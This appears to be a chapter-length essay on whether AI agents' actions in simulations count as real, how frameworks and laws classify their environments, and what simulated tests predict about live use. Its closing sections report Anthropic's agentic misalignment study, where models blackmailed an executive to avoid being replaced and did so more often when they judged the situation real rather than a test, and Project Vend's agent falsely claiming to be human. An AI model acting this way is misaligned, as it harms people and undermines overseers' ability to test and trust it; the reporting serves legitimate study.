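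The hardest cases are worlds that contain no human players. In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues (2023) created a small simulated town with 25 characters and used a language model to decide what each one did. They wrote that these agents "wake up, cook breakfast, and head to work".

The software gave the language model a description of a character and some of the character's memories and plans. The model generated a sentence about what the character was doing. The software then moved the character to the right place on a map and prompted the model to describe how the action would change any object involved. If a character made coffee, for instance, the coffee machine's status might change from "off" to "brewing coffee". A user could change the status of a character's stove to "burning", and the character would turn it off and make breakfast again.

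Nobody in this town cooks in the ordinary sense, because there is no food or heat, and Brey specifically rules out baking by a virtual act. Chalmers could say that the characters *virtually* cook, but only if something in the town plays the role of cooking. Declos argues that a door in a virtual world that never opens isn't even a virtual door, only a picture of one. The town's stove is a doubtful case by that standard, because characters notice and respond to its status, but no simulated heat passes from it to a simulated egg.

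This also limits how far Chalmers's boldest claims apply to the town. In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers argues that most of our beliefs about the world would be true even if we were living in a simulation, because the simulation would have roughly the same causal structure as an unsimulated world. A stove whose behaviour consists of a few words of text has nothing like the causal structure of a physical stove. A much more detailed simulation, in which eggs had proteins that set when heated, could more plausibly be said to contain virtual cooking.

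The program also doesn't seem to be pretending to cook. A child who stirs an empty pan is pretending, because the child acts as if it held food while knowing that it doesn't. The language model is more like a novelist who writes "she made breakfast". The novelist makes it true in the story that the character made breakfast, without pretending to make it. Unlike a novelist, the model may not intend anything by its sentences, but they still determine what happens in the town.

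So the program updates records, and in the fiction that those records support, a character cooks. Both sides could accept this description, though it leaves open whether the fiction needs an audience. Bucchioni and Declos (2023) propose in *The constitution of virtual objects* that digital entities and mental states together constitute virtual entities. If so, the town may contain only data when it runs overnight with nobody watching, unless the designers' earlier thoughts are enough or the characters have minds. Fraser's coin suggests an easier answer, which is that the designers have already settled which records represent a stove, so those records represent one even when nobody is thinking about it.

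Some of what the characters did comes much closer to real action. Park and colleagues gave one character the idea of holding a Valentine's Day party. Over two simulated days, the news spread to 12 others, and five of them came. No one ate or danced, but information really passed from one character's memory to another's and changed what the second one did. A program can pass on information, just as a virtual calculator can calculate, because neither task requires a particular material. It is less clear whether the characters *invited* one another, because an invitation is an institutional act and no person had accepted any rules about invitations in the town.

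### The egg-buying program in two games

In the closed game, the egg-buying program's character pays 500 coins for a carton. Suppose the company behind a second game will exchange 100 coins for a dollar. A carton costs 500 coins there too, and the coins belong to the customer who gave the program its instruction. When the program outputs "buy one carton" in this second game, the customer loses $5.

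The table applies each account to the two games. It leaves aside Brey's requirement of a human user.

| Account | Closed game | Game with exchangeable coins |
|---|---|---|
| Brey | A simulated purchase, with no institutional effect outside the game | The program really spends money, on simulated eggs |
| Chalmers | A real digital event, in which virtual eggs and coins change hands | The same kind of digital event, which is now also a payment |
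| McDonnell and Wildman | It is fictional that the character buys eggs | The same fiction, with a real loss of $5 |
| Juul | As much of a purchase as the designers implemented | The payment is real, and the eggs are still half-real at most |
| Champagne | A display of a purchase | A display of eggs that costs the customer $5 |
| Fraser | A virtual purchase, given how people designed and understand the game | A virtual purchase that also counts as spending dollars |

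These accounts disagree more about the closed game than about the game with exchangeable coins. None gives a reason to deny that the customer has lost $5 in the second game, and none implies that the customer has food in either game. For someone deciding whether to let the program play unsupervised, this agreement matters more than the dispute over what a virtual egg is.

Fictionalists have to explain how an act of make-believe can cost money. Poker shows how this is possible, because the chips can be both props in a game and claims on the casino, which will exchange them for cash. A related objection is that people have been groped through their characters on social platforms and have experienced it as a real wrong. *Virtual fictional actions* answers that users may be acting as characters or actors within a fiction. An actor who slaps a colleague in a play can cause real pain while only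 pretending to be angry.

McDonnell (2023), in *Really just making it all up*, extends fictionalism from virtual objects to social ones, and distinguishes "consensus" fictions from "mandated" ones. If money is a fiction in this sense, then the program's order in the live shop also involves make-believe, so one could no longer distinguish the shop from the closed game by calling only the game fictional. The difference would have to lie in who takes part and how easily they can stop, since a player can quit the closed game and owe nothing, while a customer who stops believing in dollars still has to repay a bank debt.

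Who receives the $5 depends on who runs the in-game shop. If another player runs it, that player can exchange the 500 coins for cash. If the game itself runs it, the coins may disappear, and the company will never have to pay out $5 for them. Either way, the customer is poorer from the moment of purchase, even if they hadn't planned to exchange the coins until next year.

The exchange doesn't have to be official, either. Brey notes that users often reject the status an operator gives something and assign their own. If a company forbids selling coins but players sell them to one another anyway, the program can still cost its customer money by spending the coins.

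Suppose finally that the company stops exchanging coins at noon, and that nobody else will buy them. At 11:59, the program spends $5 of the customer's money by outputting "buy one carton". At 12:01, it can output the same words to the same shop and get the same virtual eggs, but the customer loses only coins that are now worth nothing outside the game. If nobody has told the program about the exchange, it cannot detect this difference.

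## How frameworks and laws classify the environment

The same output can cost a customer money in one setting and nothing in another, so matching safety rules to what a program can do requires classifying its environment as well as the program itself. Researchers and legislators have tried several ways of classifying environments, but the live shop is hard to classify under many of them.

### A score for impact and environment

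Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe AI agents on four scales: autonomy, goal complexity, generality and *efficacy*, which is the ability to perceive an environment and causally affect it. The efficacy score combines how much control a system has within its environment with how much that environment matters to human life and well-being.

One framework has four levels of impact. At the lowest level, a system only observes its environment and changes nothing. *Constrained* impact means that a system can take few actions or that its actions have small effects, typically local and temporary. *Intermediate* impact means substantial and lasting changes, and *comprehensive* impact approaches full control of the environment.

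They also distinguish three kinds of environment. In a *simulated* environment, the system acts within strict boundaries, and its operators can often reset its actions. In a *mediated* environment, it can influence the world outside simulations only through people who interpret its output, make decisions or act. In a *physical* environment, it handles tangible objects without human help, and nobody can simply reset the results.

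| Environment | Observation only | Constrained | Intermediate | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | E.0 | E.1 | E.2 | E.3 |
| Mediated | E.0 | E.2 | E.3 | E.4 |
| Physical | E.0 | E.3 | E.4 | E.5 |

For systems that do more than observe, the score is the sum of a number for impact (1 for constrained, 2 for intermediate, 3 for comprehensive) and a number for environment (0 for simulated, 1 for mediated, 2 for physical). A program with complete control of a simulated world gets 3 + 0 = 3, and so does a robot arm that can do very little in a real stockroom (1 + 2 = 3). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that higher scores mean more potential impact and so more risk, but for risk it might make more sense to multiply the two numbers, because more control over an environment where nothing matters to anyone doesn't make a system more dangerous unless it can escape that environment.

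Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score four systems:

- AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, gets E.1 because it acts only in a contained simulation of the game.
- ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2. It can influence what people think and decide, but it can't act online or in the physical world without them.
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools gets E.3. It works mainly through people but can also operate a computer and send commands to other software.
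- A Waymo self-driving car gets E.4 because its movements directly affect passengers, other vehicles and the flow of traffic.

Three cells of the matrix contain E.3, so one can't tell from the score alone whether a system dominates a simulation, has a substantial influence through people or moves a few objects. ChatGPT-3.5's score of E.2 is also a little puzzling, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call its efficacy "intermediate", and intermediate impact in a mediated environment would be E.3. They may mean that E.2 is near the middle of the whole scale. A higher score might be fairer if one counts all of a chatbot's conversations together, since they write that putting an agent into a service with hundreds of millions of users can raise its efficacy dramatically.

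### Where a live payment belongs

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel explain why efficacy needs a scale by contrasting an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes trades worth millions of dollars. The trading program doesn't fit any of their three kinds of environment, because a live market isn't a simulation, the trade needs no human go-between, and the program touches no tangible object. The egg-buying program doesn't fit either when it pays from a customer's account.

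The payment could be classed as mediated or physical, but neither category fits fully. By definition, a system in a mediated environment interacts with *physical reality* only through people, which is true of the live shop, where people pack and deliver the eggs. But the definition also says that such a system can influence the world outside simulations only indirectly, and the customer's balance falls without anyone's help. The payment could be called physical because it happens without human mediation and nobody can simply reset it, but a bank balance isn't a tangible object.

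If the impact is constrained in every case, the five settings for the egg-buying program get these scores:

| Setting | Environment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Closed game | Simulated | E.1 |
| Sandbox | Simulated | E.1 |
| Advice | Mediated | E.2 |
| Live shop | Unclear | E.2 if mediated, E.3 if physical |
| Stockroom | Physical | E.3 |

If payments count as mediated, a program that spends the customer's money gets the same score as one that only suggests spending it. A program with intermediate impact that executes trades worth millions would get E.3, no higher than the robot arm's score for moving a carton of eggs.

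Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's treatment of Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggests how they might respond. They describe its environment as primarily mediated and give it one point more than ChatGPT-3.5, apparently because its tools increase its impact. But how direct an effect is doesn't determine how large it is. A program whose only tool renames a shopping list has a direct effect, but a trivial one. If a chatbot talks someone into selling a house, the effect is large even though it depends entirely on that person.

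A fourth row for live digital environments would cover the payment, but someone would still have to decide how many points the row should add. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that environments differ in how long changes last, whether anyone can reverse them, and how they affect others. Live digital systems vary widely in all these respects. A transfer to a thief may be permanent, while anyone can restore an online encyclopedia article that a program has spoiled. Physical environments vary just as widely, so it may be better to grade an environment directly on these criteria than on whether it consists of objects or data.

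Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe their scores as heuristics for judging a system in advance, and efficacy as only a loose proxy for a system's causal power. They say the relative weights of the three environments may need adjusting, and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility could become further dimensions. They also see a case for reassessing agents regularly in each deployment, because the same model can have a very different profile with different tools.

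The framework suggests that agents in fully contained environments may need only basic controls. Reassessment matters because some agents leave those environments. When the Qwen model went from its test websites to the real Reddit mid-test, it moved out of the simulated category, and controls suited to a simulation were no longer enough.

### Why AlphaGo scores so low

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score AlphaGo E.1, which means constrained impact in a simulation. Yet they also write that AlphaGo has complete mastery of its domain, and they define a system's capabilities within an environment as its control over outcomes. AlphaGo has a great deal of control over who wins at Go, so by that definition its impact looks comprehensive, which would make it E.3.

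They explain that the rules of Go constrain AlphaGo, which can affect the outcome of a game but can't change the rules or the structure of the board. On this reading, impact means how much of its environment a system can change, largely regardless of its skill. A beginner can make the same moves as AlphaGo, so the two would have the same impact even though AlphaGo plays far better.

The idea is coherent, but empowerment, the measure they suggest in a footnote, doesn't support the low score. AlphaGo can place the first stone on any of 361 points, and each choice produces a different position, so it has the maximum possible control over the next position. Its score as a share of that maximum is 1, well inside their "comprehensive" range.

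Another possible reason for the low score is that effects on a Go board are local and temporary, which fits the definition of constrained impact. But simulated environments are by definition bounded and often resettable. If these features also lower the impact level, they count twice, and hardly any system in a simulation could score above E.1. The cells for intermediate and comprehensive impact make more sense if one judges impact by the standards of the simulated world. A program that can build cities or rewrite the laws of physics in a game would then have comprehensive impact, even if someone resets the game afterwards.

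AlphaGo also had effects outside its simulation. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in a public match. By Brey's standard that was a real win, because a Go match doesn't need any particular material and the organizers accepted the result. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel mention that people had to make sure AlphaGo's games followed tournament rules, but they still describe it as acting solely in a simulated environment. That description fits AlphaGo's training games against itself better than its match against Lee.

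### Physical, digital and abstract environments

Bent divides environments into physical, digital and abstract ones. The live payment takes place in a digital environment, because a bank's ledger is digital. A copy of the ledger on a test machine is also digital, so the scheme doesn't make Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's distinction between simulated environments and others.

Bent includes abstract environments, such as spaces of mathematical theorems and ethical frameworks, to allow for future systems that act in neither physical nor digital spaces. It is hard to see how a system could act *on* such things. Suppose a program proposes a step in a proof, proof-checking software reports what remains to be proved, and the program proposes another step. This is a loop of action and observation, but it changes only the unfinished proof, which is a file on a computer, and not whether the theorem is true.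 If an environment must be something a system can affect, this program's environment seems to be digital.

Bent's more detailed example of an abstract environment is a digital marketing program that adjusts advertising campaigns across several platforms. But these campaigns run on live websites and cost money, so they belong in the same category as the bank's ledger. Bent also describes the characters in Park and colleagues' simulated town as navigating physical spaces, while noting that they act in a sandbox. These descriptions may just be loose, but they show how easily the categories are confused.

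Bent also grades environmental interaction, but by its sophistication. The lowest level covers predefined actions in structured surroundings, and the highest covers new combinations of actions for unfamiliar problems. The characters in the simulated town score between intermediate and advanced, while a robot vacuum cleaner is at the lowest level. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix would probably reverse this order, with E.1 or E.2 for the characters and E.3 for the vacuum cleaner, because even its simple routines can affect physical objects, such as by knocking over a vase.

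### From "real or virtual" to "physical or virtual"

Legal definitions are usually much less detailed. In 2019, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation for economic policy, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". In 2023 they replaced "real" with "physical".

The OECD says it made the change to be consistent with other international work, and because contrasting "real" with "virtual" suggested that virtual environments aren't real, though they accept real actions from an AI system and give it real sensory inputs. By this standard, the shop in the closed game is real, because it accepts the program's order and returns a new screen. Brey and Chalmers could both agree with that. But this is a modest sense of "real", which doesn't imply that the program has spent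 any money.

A possible advantage of the old wording was that readers could take "real" to mean live rather than simulated, so that a bank's ledger was real and a test copy of it was virtual. The new wording doesn't allow this reading, and both the ledger and the copy count as virtual.

The OECD countries also changed "influencing" to "that can influence", which makes it clearer that a system can meet the definition even if nobody has used its output yet. The new wording is closer to the idea that agency is a capacity to act, which a system can have without acting.

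The US Congress had already borrowed the 2019 wording for the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. The Act defines artificial intelligence as systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments", and adds that they use inputs from machines and people to perceive such environments. Whether a bank's ledger is real or virtual makes no difference to whether the definition covers a program that edits it. The same is true of "physical or virtual", which doesn't exclude any environment if every environment is one or the other.

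### What the European Union's definition covers

The European Union adopted nearly the same wording. *Article 3* of its AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs "that can influence physical or virtual environments".

In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission treats this phrase as the last of seven elements in the definition and says it emphasises that AI systems actively affect the environments where people deploy them. This goes a little further than the Act, which requires only that a system's outputs *can* have an influence. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

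The guidelines also list systems that don't meet the definition, and the environment is never the reason. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and evaluates positions by fixed rules affects a chessboard as much as AlphaGo affects a Go board. The Commission excludes it because it uses classical methods and doesn't learn from data, whereas a program that has learned to play a game can meet the definition. The Commission also excludes software that predicts network traffic to help allocate power and bandwidth on satellites. This software affects equipment in orbit and may use machine learning, but the Commission reasons that it only makes an established kind of optimisation work better.

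The guidelines use human involvement to distinguish recommendations from decisions, but they treat both as outputs of an AI system rather than as features of its environment. People evaluate a recommendation before it has any effect, while a decision affects the system's surroundings without human intervention. For example, advice to buy eggs is a recommendation, and an automatic purchase is a decision.

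Such broad wording is defensible because the definition only determines which systems the Act could apply to, and the Commission says that the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act. Many of the stricter rules depend on what a system is for. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it can keep someone from getting a job, even though it handles only data.

*Mind the Gap* (2026) is much more critical of how laws and policies define agentic AI. It argues that if a legal framework misdescribes the technology, its obligations will target the wrong features, and liability will fall on organisations that don't control the risks. This criticism is weaker when applied to the phrase "physical or virtual environments", because almost nothing in the Act depends on whether an environment is physical or virtual. The Act's rules on testing do depend on the kind of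 environment, but they use a different distinction.

### Where the AI Act separates simulated from real

The European Union's AI Act defines "testing in real-world conditions" as temporary testing outside "a laboratory or otherwise simulated environment". The Act generally doesn't apply to testing a system before it goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Article 60 lets companies run real-world tests on many high-risk systems if they follow a testing plan. The tests can last up to six months, with one possible extension of the same length, and participants generally have to give informed consent.

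A company developing a program that ranks job applicants might test it on invented applications. This is a simulated environment, where a bad ranking hurts nobody. If the company tests the program in a real hiring round instead, it is testing in real-world conditions. The software and data format may be identical in both tests, and under the Act's general definition of an AI system, both take place in a virtual environment.

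The distinction between simulated and real-world conditions is different from the distinction between virtual and physical ones. A robot in a laboratory's mock kitchen handles real plates, but the Act groups laboratories with simulated environments. A program that places orders in a live online shop handles no physical objects, but it is working in real-world conditions. The classification seems to depend on whether the test affects people going about their ordinary business.

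Some cases are harder to classify, such as a company testing its ranking program on real applications from a hiring round that ended last year. The rules on real-world testing are meant to protect people from the effects of a test, and this test can no longer affect whether the applicants get the job, so it makes sense to call it a simulation. The company would still have to obey data protection law, because the applicants' personal information is real.

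The Act's use of the word "sandbox" can also mislead readers who know it as a programmer's term for a closed technical environment. In the Act, an "AI regulatory sandbox" is a framework in which companies develop and test systems under an authority's supervision. These tests can take place in real-world conditions, so a program in a regulatory sandbox could turn down a real applicant.

The Act does single out physical settings in its rules on biometric identification, which means recognising people by features such as their faces. Under these rules, a "publicly accessible space" has to be a physical place, such as a public square, so a public website doesn't count.

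The Act's definition of a "serious incident" is instead based on harm. A serious incident is a malfunction or other event that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of several outcomes, including death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and serious harm to property or the environment (in the everyday sense). A robot that crushes a worker and a medical chatbot whose advice leads to a patient's death could both cause serious incidents, even though the chatbot's output has an effect only because somebody follows it.

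### How regulators describe agents

The AI Act doesn't define an AI agent. In its help-page answer *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says there is broad agreement that an agent must be able to process input from its environment and carry out actions that "may interact with or affect" that environment. Its example is issuing function calls, also called tool calls.

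This description is broad enough to include a program that only looks up the price of eggs, which interacts with a shop without changing it. The example also concerns *issuing* a call, which a model does by writing text. That text can be the same whether the call goes to a live bank or a test database, so the description doesn't distinguish between them.

The Commission concludes that the Act's existing definitions are enough to cover agents. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reported that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky had asked the Commission to clarify its position, warning that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions. His concern is understandable because the Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions as outputs, but not actions. However, the list is introduced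 by "such as", so it isn't exhaustive. The Commission also describes a decision as something that produces an outcome without human intervention, which fits a program that places an order.

A system's ability to affect its surroundings matters more in other parts of the Act. According to the Commission, a model's autonomy or use of tools can help determine whether it counts as having "systemic risk", which brings extra duties for its developer. The Act also bans certain kinds of harmful manipulation, and a system can break that rule with words alone. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary.

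*The Future of Agentic AI*, a paper from the DRCF, a forum of four British regulators, describes the external environment of an agentic system as "other software systems, the physical world". By this description, the environment where actions take effect includes a bank's computers as well as physical objects. The description therefore covers the live payment, which has no place in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, but it also covers test systems, since they are software systems too.

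Singapore released a governance framework for agentic AI in January 2026, and its examples are all digital. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes the framework as saying that agents usually have some ability to plan and act independently over several steps, for instance by "searching the web or creating files". A web search changes very little beyond the information available to the program, so these examples, like the Commission's function calls, set a low bar for what counts as acting.

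Raji and Bashir treat physical machines as a separate subject. Their review of research on governing agentic AI left out studies of self-driving cars, drones and military equipment, because people govern such devices differently from software. This removed 552 of about 995 papers. The choice is understandable for a literature review, since cars already have their own regulators and safety standards. It is less practical as a general rule, because the same language model can now operate both a website and a robot arm. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale has the advantage of covering both software and physical machines.

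### What existing definitions mention

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026) compares existing definitions of AI agents and agentic AI with the parts of the OECD's own definition of an AI system. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, all 18 sources the OECD reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only 4 mention data and input. Many, but not all, mention influence on the environment.

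Some definitions of an agent don't mention any influence on an environment, but their outputs are typically actions, and their authors may have assumed that an action affects something. The authors seem to have made a similar assumption about input, since hardly anyone thinks an agent can do without it. The counts show what authors thought worth writing down, which may differ from what they thought an agent needs.

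The OECD's report summary *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes AI agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several agents working together in physical and virtual environments that are more open-ended and less predictable. Environments can also be classified by their predictability, but this is a poor guide to how much people could lose. A bank transfer nearly always does exactly what was instructed and can still ruin someone, while an online game with thousands of players may be impossible to predict even if nobody can lose anything of value in it.

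PPC Land also describes four levels of "action autonomy" in the OECD report, which divide up the territory between advice and independent action. Applied to the egg-buying program, they might look like this:

| Level | What happens |
|---|---|
| No action | The program recommends a carton, and the customer decides whether to order it |
| Low | The program prepares the order and places it only if the customer approves |
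| Medium | The program places the order unless the customer stops it |
| High | The program places the order without involving the customer |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's mediated category covers the first two levels, because nothing happens until the customer decides. The medium level fits the category badly, because the program can act without a decision from the customer. If the program announces at midnight that it will buy a carton at one o'clock unless the customer objects, the $31.43 leaves a sleeping customer's account just as it would have without the announcement.

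## What behaviour in a simulation shows about behaviour outside it

If the egg-buying program completes 95 of 100 orders in the sandbox copy of a web shop, the customer might conclude that it can order eggs in the live shop. The customer might also expect it to behave as well there as it did in the sandbox, and not buy 40 cartons to get a discount. Whether the conclusion about ability is right depends mostly on how closely the copy matches the live shop. Conduct also depends on the program, because one that responds to signs that it is being tested may act differently in the live shop even if the copy is nearly perfect.

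### Robots in simulators and on hardware

Some of the best evidence about ability comes from robots, because researchers can run the same control program, or *policy*, in a simulator and on a physical robot. They want to rely on the simulator because hardware tests are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly.

In *RoboWorld* (2026), the simulator is a neural network that predicts what happens after each of the robot's movements. Researchers ran eight policies in it from the same starting conditions as in RoboArena, which ranks policies by testing them on real robots. The simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.989, where 1 would mean that all eight pairs of scores lay on a straight line. The correlation was lower with fewer trials.

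*X2Real* (2026), a technical report from X Square Robot, gives a correlation of 0.84 between scores in its simulator and real scores, so the simulated scores account for about 71% of the variation in the real ones (0.84² ≈ 0.71). The developers had adjusted the simulated arms to match the real arms' positions to within millimetres under the same commands, so arm position was probably not the main source of the remaining error.

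The correlation depends on the policies as well as the simulator. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a mean of 0.911 for its own simulator and a figure more than 0.59 lower, so at most about 0.32, for an older one, PolaRiS. Yet *PolaRiS* (2025) had reported a strong correlation, based on 20 real attempts per policy in each setting. One likely reason for the difference is that PolaRiS predicts better when the policies first get a little extra training on simulated data, a step *SimFoundry* skipped.

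Even a perfect correlation between simulated and real success rates doesn't mean that a robot will succeed as often on hardware as in the simulator. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 60% and 40% of simulated attempts, but in only 40%, 30% and 20% of real ones. The correlation is exactly 1, although every policy succeeds half as often in reality. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared policies from 20 matched starting positions on each of four tasks, and found strong correlations along with a bias of roughly this sort. The paper argues that the simulator is still useful, because a policy that does much better in it will probably do better on the robot too. A customer could therefore use the simulator to help choose between two robots, but not to learn how often the better one will fail.

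Robotics researchers also measure whether a simulator puts policies in the right order. Let *R*ᵢ be the success rate of policy *i* on hardware, and let *N* be the number of policies. The *mean maximum rank violation* is

MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ|,

where the maximum covers only the policies *j* that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of *i*, and is zero if there are none. The three policies above score 0, since the simulator has them in the right order. *SimFoundry* reports 0.018, so on average a policy's worst misranking involved a real difference of under two percentage points. Such a small difference hardly matters, and 20 real attempts couldn't detect it anyway. A robot that succeeds half of the time will typically miss 50% by about 11 points in a run of 20.

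The gap between simulator and robot comes from appearance, physics and control. The *X2Real* developers estimated the mass of many simulated objects from their volume and inferred a rough class of material from how the objects look, so a simulated egg carton could be heavier or more slippery than a real one. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025), researchers tuned the simulated lighting until the policies did as well as possible. This is a little like Shakey's rubber baseboards, except that the researchers also tested a real robot with some of the objects and used the simulator to extend those results to others.

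A policy can also overfit to one particular simulation. The best policy in *X2Real* succeeded in 53.9% of attempts under conditions like those it had trained on, and in 34.3% under unfamiliar ones. Both figures come from the same simulator, so part of the apparent gap between simulation and reality may be due to unfamiliar conditions.

### Copied websites and live ones

The evidence on web programs is harder to interpret, because tests on copied pages usually differ from tests on live sites in other ways too. *WebCanvas* (2024) took 542 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection based on saved pages, and adapted them for the live web. Models that did well on saved pages didn't always do well on the live sites. The best model on the live sites, GPT-4 Turbo, completed 23.1% of the tasks.

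*An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) introduced another test of this kind, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Most of the programs it tested completed only about 30% of the tasks. When *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran the same tasks with 12 language models, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest, at 42.3%. Those models are all well behind today's best, so the scores are better evidence of the difference between saved and live pages in 2025 than of what programs can do now.

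The software around the model also made some difference. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 40.0% with one package, at a cost of $1,577, and 36.7% with another, at a cost of $246. Strict marking may also explain some failures. According to *From Off-Policy to On-Policy* (2026), a program has to apply the right search filters and match any price range exactly. A program that finds eggs for under $32 when the task said $30 fails, whether the shop is live or copied. The paper also reports that 74 of the 300 tasks took people at least 11 steps.

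Some obstacles exist only on live sites. *AgentBay* (2025) mentions redesigns, which can move a button overnight, and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs out. *WebCanvas* found that results also varied with the location of the computer's internet address. A copy of a shopping site usually has none of these problems, because its builders want programs to use it and nobody changes it between tests.

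A program may have every skill needed to order eggs from an online shop but be unable to change the shop's records until it gets past a CAPTCHA. Whether it has the "ability" to order eggs depends on whether the word means having those skills or being able to use them on that site. A sandbox can show that a program has the skills, but whether it can use them on a live site depends partly on whether the site's owner wants to deal with programs.

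### A vending machine in a simulation and in an office

Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, has tested models on the same kind of business in a simulation and in the physical world. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the latest simulated version, in which a model runs a vending machine business for a simulated year. The model orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and pays a daily fee. The score is the average of five runs.

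The physical version began in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month (Anthropic, *Project Vend*, 2025). Claudius was told to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss. At one point it also claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer.

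In the second phase, Claudius used newer models and had better tools, such as a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It also had a manager called Seymour Cash, which was another copy of the same model. Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (2025) reports that the business largely stopped having weeks with a loss and spread to New York and London. The manager may not have helped much. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests to treat customers leniently as it refused.

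Other mistakes would have been hard to foresee when designing a simulation. Claudius and its manager were ready to fix a price in advance for a large amount of onions, until an employee told them that an American law from 1958 bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security officer at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. An employee also persuaded Claudius, without evidence, that a vote to name the manager had made a colleague, Mihir, the actual chief executive.

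The simulation left out people who enjoy tricking a shopkeeper. A programmer can write simulated customers who haggle, but is less likely to think of one who invents an election result. Anthropic concludes that simulations such as Vending-Bench "only get you so far". Designers can add a trick once they have seen it, and Vending-Bench 2 includes hostile suppliers, partly because of what happened in real deployments. Petersson (2026), a co-founder of Andon Labs, describes in the talk *Vending-Bench* how to turn records from real cafes and shops into repeatable tests. Each of these improvements comes after someone has met the problem in a real deployment, so the simulation will tend to lag behind.

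The office shop left things out too. People delivered the items and filled the shelves, whereas code delivers the stock in the simulation, and Claudius could pay for things only through a person. Much of what Claudius did to the fridge was therefore a mediated effect. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes a similar arrangement across seven machines, whose agents could pay the company to help with ordering and restocking.

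It is hard to say how well a model's Vending-Bench score predicts its profits in an office, because Anthropic changed the model, the tools and the instructions during the experiment. The customers also grew tired of pressing Claudius for discounts, which may explain some of the improvement. The business has kept growing, however, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that the experiment led to AI-run stores and cafes within a year.

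### Blackmail in a fictional company

Researchers invent situations to test whether a model would do serious harm, because they can't wait for the harm to happen. In 2025, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* reported how 16 models behaved in fictional companies. In the best-known scenario, the model manages a company's email and can send messages without approval. It reads that an executive, Kyle Johnson, will replace it later that day, and that he is having an affair.

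Claude Opus 4 used the affair to blackmail him in 86% of runs. The figure rose to 96% when its instructions also gave it a goal that conflicted with the company's new direction. With neither a threat nor a goal conflict, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone.

Anthropic then added a notice to the scenario telling Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. In 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real 21.4% of the time and that it was an evaluation 64.8% of the time. It didn't commit itself in the remaining 13.8%. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it had called the situation real (about 59 of 107) and in 6.5% of those where it had called it an evaluation (about 21 of 324).

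If the difference carries over to live use, the overall rate in a test could be badly misleading. In the 431 runs where Opus 4 took a view on whether the situation was real, it blackmailed Johnson about 19% of the time. If the same model met the same situation in live use and considered it real nine times out of ten, the rate would be 0.9 × 55.1% + 0.1 × 6.5%, or about 50%. The blogger thezvi, in *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, likewise took the two figures as a bad sign for future evaluations.

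This calculation assumes that calling the situation real made the model more likely to blackmail. The study can't establish that, because Anthropic didn't decide at random which runs the model would consider real. The model wrote its view and then acted in the same run, and something else may have influenced both. For example, a run that happened to start in a dramatic tone might have been more likely both to call the situation real and to end in a threat. Anthropic also warns that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produces its behaviour. Even in the runs where it called the situation real, Opus 4 blackmailed less often than in runs without the notice, so being asked the question may itself have affected its behaviour.

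Anthropic also cautioned that its researchers had revised the scenario repeatedly to make two of the company's own models misbehave more often, and had closed off the harmless options, for instance by implying that the other directors were out of reach. It added that the emails put the affair and the replacement side by side, so a model may have used the affair simply because it seemed to be there for that purpose. At the time, Anthropic knew of no case of this behaviour in live use.

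### What newer models do

Most newer models from the large American companies don't blackmail anyone in this scenario. heise online's *Anthropic finds answer* reports the company's statement that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has passed the test perfectly. *From 8B to frontier* found rates of 0% to 1% for GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and three recent Claude models, even when they were told that no human would review their actions. DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model, blackmailed 94% of the time. A model that does well in this scenario can still do badly in another. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small older model, never blackmailed anyone but leaked secrets in 49% of runs of a different scenario.

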